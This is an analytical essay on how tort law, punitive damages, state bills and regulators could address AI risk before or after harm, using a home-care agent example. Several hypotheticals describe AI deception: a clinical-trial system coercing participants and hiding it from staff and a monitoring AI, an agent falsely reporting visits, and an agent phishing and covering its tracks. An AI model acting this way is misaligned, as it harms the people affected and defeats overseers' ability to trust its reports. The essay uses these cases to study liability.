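Adar and Perry base their efficiency argument on Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a person is careless if he fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Precautions must be taken before an injury to prevent it, so Adar and Perry see no economic reason to wait for one when a court can already identify the carelessness. The threat of paying for injuries does not always make people careful enough, because they may misjudge the risk, have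 insurance, or be unable to pay.

Suppose a flaw in the home-care agent gives each of 10,000 clients a 1 per cent chance of an injury that would cost $200,000, and the developer could remove the flaw for $3 million. Each client's expected loss is $2,000. The developer should expect 100 injuries and $20 million in losses in total, so it is careless not to spend the $3 million. Under what Adar and Perry call risk-based damages, a court would award each client about $2,000. The table shows what would happen if some clients were later injured, assuming everyone claims whatever the rule allows.

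| Rule | Uninjured client receives | Injured client receives | Developer's expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for injury only | $0 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Risk award, plus full damages for injury | $2,000 | $202,000 | $40 million |
| Risk award, deducted from damages for injury | $2,000 | $200,000 in total | $39.8 million |
| One claim each, and everyone takes the risk award | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20 million |

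Compensating clients for both risk and injury produces the over-deterrence Easterbrook warned about in the tyre case. Deducting the risk payment from the injury payment makes little difference, because the 9,900 uninjured clients still keep their $2,000.

Adar and Perry reply that Easterbrook was discussing strict liability. Under a negligence standard, the developer can avoid damages by spending $3 million, and it will prefer to do so whether the damages would be $20 million or $40 million. The larger sum becomes a problem if courts make mistakes. Suppose that removing the flaw would cost $30 million. Leaving it in place is not negligent, because the repair costs more than the harm it would prevent. If the developer expects a court to find it negligent anyway, it will still refuse to make the repair when damages are $20 million, but when they are $40 million it will spend $30 million to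 prevent $20 million of harm. Adar and Perry accept this point but say that nobody knows how common such mistakes are. Courts would probably make more of them about the right balance between preventing falls and protecting privacy than about brakes.

One way to avoid double payment is to allow each client only one claim, either for the risk or for a later injury. If all the clients face the same risk, the developer's expected bill stays at $20 million however many of them claim early. But a client who takes $2,000 for the risk and then breaks her hip is left $198,000 short, and Adar and Perry admit this may seem harsh.

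The developer could also pay more if clients knew their own risks. Suppose that half of them had a 0.2 per cent chance of injury and the other half a 1.8 per cent chance, but the court still awarded everyone $2,000. The safer half would take the money, which would cost the developer $10 million. The others would wait, and about 90 of them would be injured, which would cost another $18 million. The developer would then pay $28 million in total for $20 million of expected harm.

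Christopher Schroeder proposed avoiding these problems by making defendants pay only for risk, into a fund for people who are later injured. Here the developer would pay in $20 million, which would cover 100 injuries at $200,000 each. If there were 120 injuries, the fund would be $4 million short. Adar and Perry object that the scheme looks more like administrative fines than tort law, and that it would be extremely expensive to run.

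### Why Adar and Perry prefer injunctions

When each person's risk is 1 per cent, there are 100 possible claimants for every one who will be injured. Each would have to prove how likely the injury was and how bad it would be, without an actual injury as evidence. A separate lawsuit over $2,000 could easily cost more than that. Adar and Perry expect few people to sue, because most will never learn of the risk or will not care enough about it. That may be wrong for an AI system, since one news report could alert all its users. They also suggest class actions, which would work better here because the clients would all be complaining about the same flaw.

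Adar and Perry think an injunction will often be the best remedy. One client could obtain an order that made the agent safer for all 10,000 clients, and the developer would pay only the $3 million it should have spent already. They would start from a presumption in favour of an injunction where personal safety is at stake and the defendant could take simple, effective precautions. An injunction could have helped Buckley only while his employer was still exposing him to asbestos.

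Adar and Perry would also allow several kinds of payment. Nominal damages are a trivial sum awarded to recognize that the defendant wronged the claimant, and a court could award them even after the risk had ended. Punitive damages would require outrageous conduct, such as releasing an agent after tests showed that it left people on the floor. Disgorgement would take away what the developer gained from its carelessness, usually the money it saved on precautions. In this example it saved $3 million, or $300 per client, which is much less than the risk-based award of $2,000. Adar and Perry think disgorgement is fairest when a defendant knowingly skipped a precaution to save money.

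### Where courts already respond to risk

Some American courts make defendants pay for medical monitoring, the kind of check-ups Buckley sought, even when the claimant has no symptoms. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement* (Schwartz and Appel, 2024) dates the first of these claims to the 1980s. Other courts reject them. In *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020), for example, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the injury requirement gives judges and juries a workable standard and keeps trivial claims out of court.

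The American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements of the law influence courts in every state, has been drafting a rule in favour of medical monitoring since 2019. Its first version allowed a person to recover the cost if four conditions were met:

- The defendant's wrongful conduct exposed her to a significant risk of serious future bodily harm.
- Monitoring is reasonable and necessary to prevent or reduce that harm.
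- She has paid for it, will pay for it, or would pay if she could afford to.
- The defendant's liability is not indeterminate.

The drafters first said that a slim majority of courts accepted such claims. Schwartz and Appel, institute members who oppose the rule, respond that even the drafters could find only sixteen states that appeared to allow them in some form. Other surveys found about a dozen. The institute's governing Council did not tentatively approve a version of the rule until October 2022. In 2024 the rule was still in a tentative draft, which required a "significantly increased risk" of a particular serious bodily harm. A final rule needs approval from both the Council and the general membership, and courts could still reject it.

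These claims cover the cost of check-ups but do not compensate for the risk itself. The closest equivalent for the home-care client might be an alarm pendant, if a court accepted that as a form of monitoring. The pendant would bring help sooner after a fall, and the developer would be liable only to a known group of clients. It would be harder to decide whether a 1 per cent risk is significant.

Claims for the risk itself are much less successful. In 2001, Heinzerling and Hoffman found that courts generally required proof that the disease was more likely than not to develop. A person who sued early might also lose the right to sue again if she became ill. Courts are more generous in "lost chance" cases, where a careless doctor has reduced a patient's chance of recovery. Adar and Perry explain that damages in these cases equal the reduction in that chance multiplied by the full award. If eight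 hours on the floor cut a client's chance of walking again from 60 to 40 per cent, and the full award would be $200,000, this method would give her $40,000. However, courts apply the doctrine only in narrowly defined cases and might not extend it to home care.

European law went further in a 2015 case about pacemakers. According to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015), Boston Scientific's German arm had told doctors in 2005 that a seal might degrade and cause the battery to run out early, and recommended that they consider replacing the devices. The EU's highest court ruled that if a model of medical device has a potential defect, all devices of that model can count as defective. RAPS's *Boston Scientific Ordered to Pay Surgical Costs* explains that nobody had to show that a patient's own device was faulty. The replacement surgery counted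 as damage, so the company had to pay for it.

According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2015), this covers only replacements needed to restore the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. The case also concerned implanted defibrillators, which doctors might have been able to switch off. Lonardo, in a commentary for King's College London, notes that the Court left the German courts to decide whether patients had needed surgery to remove the defibrillators.

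The ruling applied the EU's Product Liability Directive, which does not require fault (Bergkamp, 2017, *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?*). Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) read the decision as limited to life-sustaining medical devices with a raised risk of failure. If courts extended it to software, a client could easily show that her home-care agent had the flaw, since every copy of the same version would have it. She would find it harder to show damage, because the developer could replace the agent overnight, without the surgery needed to replace a pacemaker.

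Data breaches raise a similar problem. When a hacker copies people's records from a careless company, those people face a risk of identity theft, and monitoring their accounts is the nearest equivalent to a medical check-up. If they sued for damages in federal court, under *TransUnion* they would have to show some concrete harm apart from the risk.

Courts can also forbid conduct that threatens future harm by granting a *quia timet* injunction. Adar and Perry say that the claimant must show a high probability of harm, and they know of no negligence cases in which courts have granted such an injunction. The test is hard to meet. In the home-care example, the flaw will almost certainly injure some of the 10,000 clients, but each client can show only a 1 per cent chance of being injured.

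### What the home-care client could seek

The next table sets out the client's options while she remains uninjured. Those marked "proposed" depend on Adar and Perry's reform.

| Remedy | Status | What she must prove about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Quia timet* injunction | Exists, but courts rarely grant it | A high probability of injury |
| Cost of monitoring | Available in some US states | Under the institute's 2020 draft, a significant risk of serious bodily harm that monitoring could reduce |
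| Damages for increased risk | Rarely available | That injury is more likely than not |
| Injunction against negligence | Proposed | A continuing unreasonable risk |
| Nominal damages | Proposed | An unreasonable risk, even if it has ended |
| Punitive damages | Proposed | An unreasonable risk and outrageous conduct |
| Disgorgement | Proposed | An unreasonable risk and the amount the developer gained |
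| Risk-based damages | Proposed | An unreasonable risk, with an estimate of its probability and the cost of the injury |

Under the proposed remedies, a client would have to prove a much lower probability of injury than a claim for increased risk requires now. In the example, removing the flaw costs $300 per client and the injury would cost $200,000, so under Hand's formula the risk is unreasonable if each client's chance of injury is above 0.15 per cent. Today she would have to show a chance above 50 per cent to recover for the risk itself. The threshold rises when the developer has fewer clients. If the same repair cost $3 million but the developer had only 100 clients, it would cost $30,000 per client, and the risk would be unreasonable only above 15 per cent. In either case, the client would probably need the developer's test results or the agent's records to prove her chance of injury.

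The reform could also disadvantage her if she were injured later. Adar and Perry presume that the time limit for suing over the risk would start when the developer acted carelessly, which could be years before she fell. Once she knew she had a claim, she might also have to take reasonable steps to protect herself. She could claim back the cost of buying a pendant, but if she decided not to buy one, a court might refuse damages for any injury it would have prevented.

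The reform would help her less if the agent's mistake was to send too many carers. She would no longer have to show an injury, but she would still have to show an unreasonable risk to an interest that negligence law protects. Adar and Perry list life, health, property and freedom of movement among those interests, but include emotional well-being only "to some extent".

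## The view that courts should wait for a harm and then charge for the wider risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro, proposes keeping the harm requirement but changing what a developer owes once someone is harmed. A home-care client would still need to be injured to have a claim, but she could then recover her own loss and, in some cases, punitive damages for a much larger disaster that the developer had risked but that never happened. Adar and Perry's risk-based damages, by contrast, would compensate people before any accident. Weil's paper is mainly about extreme dangers, up to human extinction.

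### Losses too large to collect

The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount a court could collect. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might leave people alive but no working courts. A disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance. Weil calls all these losses practically non-compensable.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Weil says that the largest insurance policies currently cover around $10 billion. Filan points out that American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. Weil's paper put the limit of what is insurable at $1 trillion, but in practice he would start with a low figure and raise it for any developer that showed it could buy more cover.

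Beyond that limit, extra danger does not increase what the company can lose. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent chance of $5 trillion. If the developer is liable for any harm it causes, it stands to lose everything it owns either way, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Yet the expected harm is $10 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second. Weil wants the developer to face that $40 billion difference when it chooses.

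### What a small accident can reveal

Weil's main example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from a less capable AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

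The company can afford to compensate the people injured in the trial, but Weil worries about how the injuries came about. The system pursued its goal by means its operators did not want and concealed what it was doing. It may have done no worse only because its goals were narrow, it planned over a short period, or it understood little about its own situation. The people who released it could not have counted on these limits. They presumably thought the system was safe, and their mistake could have led to far more harm than the injuries in this one trial.

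Some accidents are much weaker evidence of a wider risk than others. If the home-care agent misreads a calendar and misses a visit, and the client falls and breaks a hip, the error is poor evidence of anything worse. If the agent instead cancels the visit to save money and tells the care company that the carer went, the injury is the same, but there is now evidence that the model deceives the people in charge of it. That deception matters more than the fall if the developer has sold the same model to hospitals and power companies.

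### The formula

Suppose that releasing a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 million. If every release led to one accident that a court could deal with, the court could add $10 million to the damages for that accident. If only one release in ten led to such an accident, the court would have to add $100 million, because it would collect nothing for the other nine. Developers would then pay an average of $10 million per release in added damages, which equals the expected loss.

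Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a general formula for the punitive damages due to one claimant:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the claimant's punitive damages.
- N is the total expected harm that nobody could practically be made to pay for, here $10 million.
- CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm that courts could compensate.
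- EP measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

If the accident costs the claimant $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of happening, CT is $100,000. CP divided by CT is then 10. If the last fraction is 1, S is $100 million.

This result depends on reading CT as the harm expected at the time of release. Weil defines it that way, but he later describes estimating it from how much harm the system "has actually done". If CT is the actual harm, it is $1 million and S is only $10 million. A developer with a one-in-ten chance of an accident would then expect to pay $1 million for a $10 million risk.

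Weil's clinical-trial example raises the same problem. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. That charges the developer for the full risk only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If the accident had a one in ten chance of happening, each participant should receive $200 million.

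The last fraction in the formula varies the charge between accidents. It uses what Weil, borrowing from economics, calls elasticity, which measures how much the precautions that reduce the claimant's expected injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. Suppose the system in the $10 trillion example has a 5 per cent chance of an accident caused by deception and a 5 per cent chance of one caused by bad arithmetic, each costing $1 million. If the elasticities are 1 and 0.2, the average is 0.6. The deception accident would then carry about $167 million in punitive damages and the arithmetic accident about $33 million. The expected total is still $10 million, but more of it falls on the accident more closely related to the catastrophe.

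A developer can't lower its expected total charge just by making small accidents rarer. If it halves the chance of an accident without making a catastrophe less likely, each remaining accident carries twice the charge. If it makes a catastrophe less likely, it pays less even if the number of small accidents stays the same. It can avoid the charge, however, by eliminating small accidents altogether, because then nobody has a case in which to claim. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper, Weil accepts that liability could give companies a strong incentive to do this without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He relies on the elasticity weight to limit the problem.

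Someone also has to estimate N. Weil suggests that organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, could study particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would take it. If those were 1 per cent and one in 10,000, the combined chance would be one in a million. Adding up the expected harm from the routes studied gives a minimum for N, since no one can list every route.

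N is supposed to be what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated at the time. Weil says that the testers may use the accident to choose which routes to study but should not raise their estimates because it happened. Yet he also sees an advantage in jurors knowing how the system failed. These positions are compatible if jurors treat the failure only as evidence of what the developer should have known, but they may find that difficult when they have just heard how a machine tricked people into a drug trial.

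### When the charge is also too large

Weil's method replaces an uncollectable loss with a smaller charge that someone might be able to collect. The more likely a warning accident is relative to the catastrophe, the smaller the charge. If an accident is 100,000 times as likely, as in the $10 trillion example, the charge is one hundred-thousandth of the catastrophe's cost. If it is only ten times as likely, the charge is a tenth of that cost. If Ramakrishnan's developer had a 10 per cent chance of a warning accident, the charge would be $100 billion for the safer release and $500 billion for the more dangerous one. The larger charge might exceed the value of everything the company owns.

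Even a tiny probability of extinction produces a very large charge. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has an expected loss of $80 billion. If one such release in ten leads to an accident, the charge for each accident must be $800 billion, which is eighty times the largest insurance policy in Weil's account. The proposal is therefore best suited to disasters that are far less likely than the accidents that would warn of them. Weil partly concedes this, saying that developers who expect few warning accidents may rationally take more risk than is good for society.

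To deal with both problems, he would require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that increase with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. A developer that could neither get insured nor raise enough capital of its own would not be allowed to release the system. The insurer would therefore assess the risk before any accident, and more cautiously than the developer. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note that insurers usually insist on a cap and might be unable to cover risks this uncertain. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also treat the availability of insurance as an open question that affects how much liability it is reasonable to impose.

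### Malice, precedent and due process

Weil accepts that current law would not support his proposal. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which he thinks claimants could rarely prove in AI cases. A developer that tested carefully but misjudged the risk would owe none, and neither would a negligent one. Ramakrishnan suggests, however, that punitive damages may well be appropriate if a developer released a model knowing it carried a highly significant risk of the behaviour that caused the injury. The home-care developer whose tests showed the agent overriding refusals at ten times the intended rate might therefore owe punitive damages, but only once someone had been hurt.

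The second obstacle is that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from a risk that did not materialise. According to Weil, courts typically award punitive damages when a defendant has already done a great deal of harm, most of which will never lead to a successful lawsuit.

That ordinary use fits the home-care agent better than Weil's extension does. Suppose the agent injures 100 clients at a cost of $200,000 each, but 75 of the families blame old age and never sue. The developer pays $5 million for $20 million of harm. A court could make up the difference by awarding each of the other 25 clients another $600,000, which would count only injuries that had happened. Weil's formula would add nothing, because a $20 million loss is insurable, so N is zero.

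The due process clause of the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court interprets it, also limits how large punitive damages can be relative to compensatory damages. Weil says that courts are reluctant to allow high multiples but that some precedents do. His punitive award is 200 times the compensation in the clinical-trial example and 100 times in the $10 trillion example. The multiple rises as the accident gets smaller or the possible catastrophe gets larger, so the limit would be most restrictive in the near misses that Weil most wants to reach.

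He argues that state courts have the power to drop the malice requirement and count unrealised risk, and that doing so would serve deterrence. Law-and-economics scholars have long criticised the malice requirement on the same ground. But courts could not easily make the change for AI alone, and he thinks legislation is more likely. A legislature could also announce the rule before the first accident, and liability can influence a release only if the developer expects it. A legislature could not override a constitutional limit, though.

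The award may also be unfair, because each trial participant would receive $20.1 million for a $100,000 injury, almost all of it for a danger to other people. This fits poorly with Goldberg and Zipursky's theory of recourse, in which a claimant sues over a wrong to herself. Weil considers paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. That would reduce the windfall but make the award look more like a public fine that a private claimant collects.

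### Strict liability and the Rhode Island bills

Punitive damages address losses too large to collect. Weil proposes strict liability because an injured person may also be unable to prove negligence. Proving it requires identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law, not building the system doesn't count as one. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, there may be no such precaution. Weil also expects courts to consider only whether the developer followed established safety practices.

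Weil would have courts treat the training and release of unpredictable advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning an uncommon activity that remains highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the argument is conceivable but point out that courts rarely add to the list of such activities and usually decline to apply the doctrine to dangerous objects that a manufacturer has already sold.

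Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because strict liability takes no account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. A model that can find flaws in software might help defenders more than attackers, yet its developer would pay for the attacks and receive nothing for the defence. Another reason concerns the choice between the $1 trillion and $5 trillion risks. Under a negligence rule, the developer has some reason to choose the safer release, because a jury may then find that it took reasonable care and owes nothing.

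Weil would solve the problem of proof within negligence law. If a model behaved in a way that closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect, the claimant could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would probably get the participants in his drug trial example to a jury. It would help less with a subtle error, such as a rate of twenty that should have been a hundred.

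Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would have introduced a narrower form of strict liability. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user could not reasonably have foreseen or detected this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. To hold the developer liable under the bill, the victims would only have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

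The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train, and to large modifications of them. It protected only non-users of the system who had suffered the kind of actual harm that negligence law requires. Courts would presume that the system had whatever state of mind they would infer in a human who acted the same way. The developer had a defence if the system had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or if it had merely performed badly in a way that would not be a tort or crime for a human. The text did not mention punitive damages, so it would have enacted only half of Weil's programme.

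The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed the House version, arguing that the original developer can see little or nothing of how other companies use its model. Senators introduced SB 358 on 21 February 2025, and on 18 March the Judiciary Committee recommended holding it for further study. The bill never left committee, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June 2025.

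Representative Lauren Carson, who had sponsored the House version, introduced a successor, H 8052, on 27 February 2026. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) lists its last action as another recommendation for further study, on 26 March 2026. The new bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), drops the computing thresholds and covers users as well as other people. It also makes both defences absolute, even against ordinary negligence claims, which could leave some people worse off than they are now. Suppose the home-care agent failed to recognise the signs of a fall because its developer had hardly tested it. If a human with the same information would not have been negligent, the client would lose the claim she now has over the careless testing.

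### Centrepiece or gap-filler

The wider disagreement is about how much tort law can contribute to AI governance. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, but they would use tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to supplement it afterwards. They doubt that tort law can deter very large harms, partly because a company can't pay more than it has and partly because judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous. Lawsuits can take years, and most settle without producing a precedent. The threat of liability may also fail to deter the developers that most need deterring, since a company that irrationally believes its model is safe will release it anyway.

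Weil answers that the first objection describes existing law, which his punitive damages would change. Legislation could settle the rules without waiting for cases, and compulsory insurance would restrain an overconfident developer. He also contrasts AI with carbon emissions, which a government can measure and tax even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. The risk from AI is hard to measure in advance, he argues, but it is often possible to trace an injury to a system and the people who built it. Regulators would have to estimate the same risks as a jury, but earlier and with less evidence. A company that must pay for all the risk it creates also has a reason to look for new safety methods as well as use the known ones.

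Van der Merwe and colleagues also object that a company may avoid investigating or recording dangers because its records could later help a claimant. Strict liability removes part of this problem, since the claimant no longer has to prove carelessness. But Weil's formula could make the problem worse, because N depends on what the developer knew or should have known, and an internal memo estimating the chance of catastrophe would be excellent evidence for a larger award. Ramakrishnan considers this effect on research serious enough to call for regulation that lets officials or neutral experts check that developers are investigating the risks.

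Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, defended a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation and thinks that state liability rules for AI are premature. According to Weil, Frazier argues that social norms about AI are still forming, that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently, and that differing state rules would burden small developers most. Weil replies that uncertainty is a reason to use liability, because regulators have to agree on the size of a risk before they can write a rule, whereas a court can wait and award damages for the injuries that occur.

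The reply works for compensatory damages, because the cost of a broken hip doesn't depend on what anyone believes about AI, but not for punitive damages, which require a jury to estimate the very risk that experts dispute. If one expert puts the chance of a $10 trillion loss at one in a million and another puts it at one in a thousand, the expected loss, N, is either $10 million or $10 billion. Weil thinks that random errors by juries do little damage as long as juries are right on average. But the company's assets or the constitutional limit would cap high awards, while low ones would stand, so the average would be too low.

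In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball objects on innovation grounds. He observes that innovative technologies, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers, have very often had limited exposure to tort claims. Weil's general answer to such arguments is that if AI benefits people who don't pay for it, governments should subsidise the beneficial work directly, through grants or prizes, instead of letting every developer pass its risks on to others. He rejects the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the liability of nuclear power companies, because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system safe.

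Weil accepts that tort law can't deal with election interference, or with a company whose published model helps its rivals and so pushes the whole industry to take less care. It would also struggle with developers in other countries and with theft by foreign governments. He would use other policies for these problems.

### Whether a moral error could trigger the charge

The drug-trial system did something its operators did not want, whereas a system with a purely moral error does what everyone wants, and everyone is mistaken. In the home-care case, the agreed threshold is a one-in-twenty chance of a fall, but the right one might be one in a hundred. That error can injure clients, but such injuries would rarely lead to punitive damages under Weil's proposal.

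One reason is that the accident would not look like a warning. The agent followed its instructions, so a jury could not infer that it might disobey or deceive people elsewhere. A model that gives too little weight to frail people at home might still do the same in hospitals across a country, and the same correction might fix both, which would give the accident a high elasticity. But to recognize this wider risk, jurors would have to see that the value was wrong, and we are assuming that they share it. Even if moral opinion changed before the trial, under Weil's rule against hindsight they would still have to go by what a reasonable person would have thought when the developer released the agent.

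Both Rhode Island bills would rule out the developer's liability earlier, because the care company intended the agent to use that threshold. The developer could also argue that the agent met the standard of care for human schedulers, who would have made the same decisions. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would not depend on anyone's intent, but a court is unlikely to put an agent that schedules home visits in that category.

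If the right threshold was one in five, the error leads to unwanted visits rather than accidents. The 2025 House bill would exclude the clients who receive them because it requires actual harm. The 2026 bill refers only to "injuries", which might include an unlawful entry, but the care company's approval would again protect the developer.

The result could be different if the mistaken value belonged to the developer alone. Suppose the developer believed that old people are better off learning to get up by themselves, and trained the agent to delay help without telling the care company. A human scheduler who delayed help for this reason would be negligent, and the care company neither intended the delay nor could have foreseen it. An injured client might have a claim under the Rhode Island approach, and a jury might reasonably ask what other beliefs the developer had trained into its models.

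## The view that regulators and prosecutors should act before harm

The fourth view is that public bodies should deal with the risk before anyone is harmed, because an uninjured client has little reason to sue and would lose under the orthodox rule. Police likewise stop drunk drivers before they hit someone, rather than relying on other road users to sue.

Someone who accepts Goldberg and Zipursky's account of tort can also accept this view, because that account restricts private lawsuits, not what a legislature may forbid. Adar and Perry's complaint that Schroeder's compensation fund looks like a system of administrative fines is also no longer an objection if an agency runs the fund.

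There are also practical reasons not to rely on victims' lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI played a part. Lawsuits also work badly when the losses fall on many people in different places. An official doesn't have to find a victim whose loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit. In the home-care case, a regulator with the right powers could demand the developer's test results while the families still blamed the falls on old age.

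### Reckless endangerment

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury", even if nobody is hurt. If someone knowingly points a gun at another person, the Code presumes both recklessness and danger, even if the person holding the gun believed it was empty. Many states have a version of this offence. New York's requires a substantial risk of serious physical injury.

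Most offences of dangerous conduct concern a particular activity, such as driving, but reckless endangerment covers any conduct. A prosecutor could therefore in principle use it against an AI developer without a new law about AI. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer was reckless and not merely negligent.

The main limit on the offence is the kind of danger it covers. The Code defines serious bodily injury as injury that creates a substantial risk of death, or that causes serious permanent disfigurement or the lasting loss or impairment of a bodily function. A broken hip that leaves an 84-year-old on the kitchen floor overnight could easily meet that definition, but the distress of a client who gets too many unwanted visits could not. Like the harm requirement in negligence, the offence therefore applies to a developer whose agent neglects people but not to one whose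 agent intrudes on them.

It is also unclear how the offence applies to small risks that many people share, because the Code refers to danger to "another person". If a flaw gave each of 10,000 clients a 1 per cent chance of injury, a prosecutor would argue that the developer had endangered whichever clients were going to fall. The defence would answer that a 1 per cent risk to each client is not substantial.

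A company can commit the offence, but under the Code's general rule only if its board or a senior manager authorised, carried out or recklessly tolerated the conduct. If the only person who understood the test results was an engineer who never passed them on, the company would have a good defence. The penalty also might not matter much to a large developer, because the Code's standard maximum fine for a misdemeanour is $1,000, although a court can raise it to twice what the offender gained.

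### Whether any developer has faced charges

No prosecutor appears to have charged an AI developer with reckless endangerment over a model's behaviour. The nearest case was brought after a death, and against a safety driver rather than a developer. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. One county attorney found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors in another county charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

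Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026). Prosecutors had read the ChatGPT logs of a student accused of killing two people and injuring six others at Florida State University a year earlier. The student had asked ChatGPT about ammunition and when the student union would be busiest.

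The prosecutors were considering a law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as if he had committed it himself. That theory would not help against an unrealised risk, because it applies only if someone commits or attempts the crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that under English law an accessory must also intend to assist or encourage the crime. An AI system cannot have that intention in the legal sense, and its developer usually does not know that the conversation is taking place. Krook's example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom a Replika chatbot encouraged in his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for the crime but did not focus on the liability of the company that made the chatbot.

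Krook would fill this gap with new offences for developers, based on corporate governance and strict liability, to cover public harm and systemic risks. Uthmeier also wants new law. In September 2026, he said he would push for criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to the News Service of Florida's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). This suggests he does not think existing law is clearly enough.

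Florida Attorney General Uthmeier is also suing OpenAI in civil court. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Uthmeier also seeks to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails. The injunction would address future risk, although the case began after people had been shot. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting.

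### The Federal Trade Commission and "likely" injury

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair business practices before they cause harm. Since 1994, the statute has defined an unfair practice as one that causes or is "likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", where consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

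This test resembles negligence but does not require that harm has already occurred. Its last part weighs risks against benefits, much as Learned Hand's formula weighs risks against the burden of precautions. A flawed home-care agent would probably meet the second part, because a client cannot inspect the system that schedules her visits. The main difficulty is deciding what "likely" means.

The FTC fought LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, for years over that word. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients, including Social Security numbers and codes for medical tests. In 2008 the security company Tiversa found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa passed the information to the FTC. There was no evidence that anyone had used the file to steal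 a patient's identity.

An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case in 2015, holding that "likely" means probable and that the agency had shown only a possibility of harm. The commissioners reversed his decision in 2016. They held that a practice can be likely to cause substantial injury even when the probability is low, if the potential injury is large enough. They also held that exposing private medical information was itself a substantial injury.

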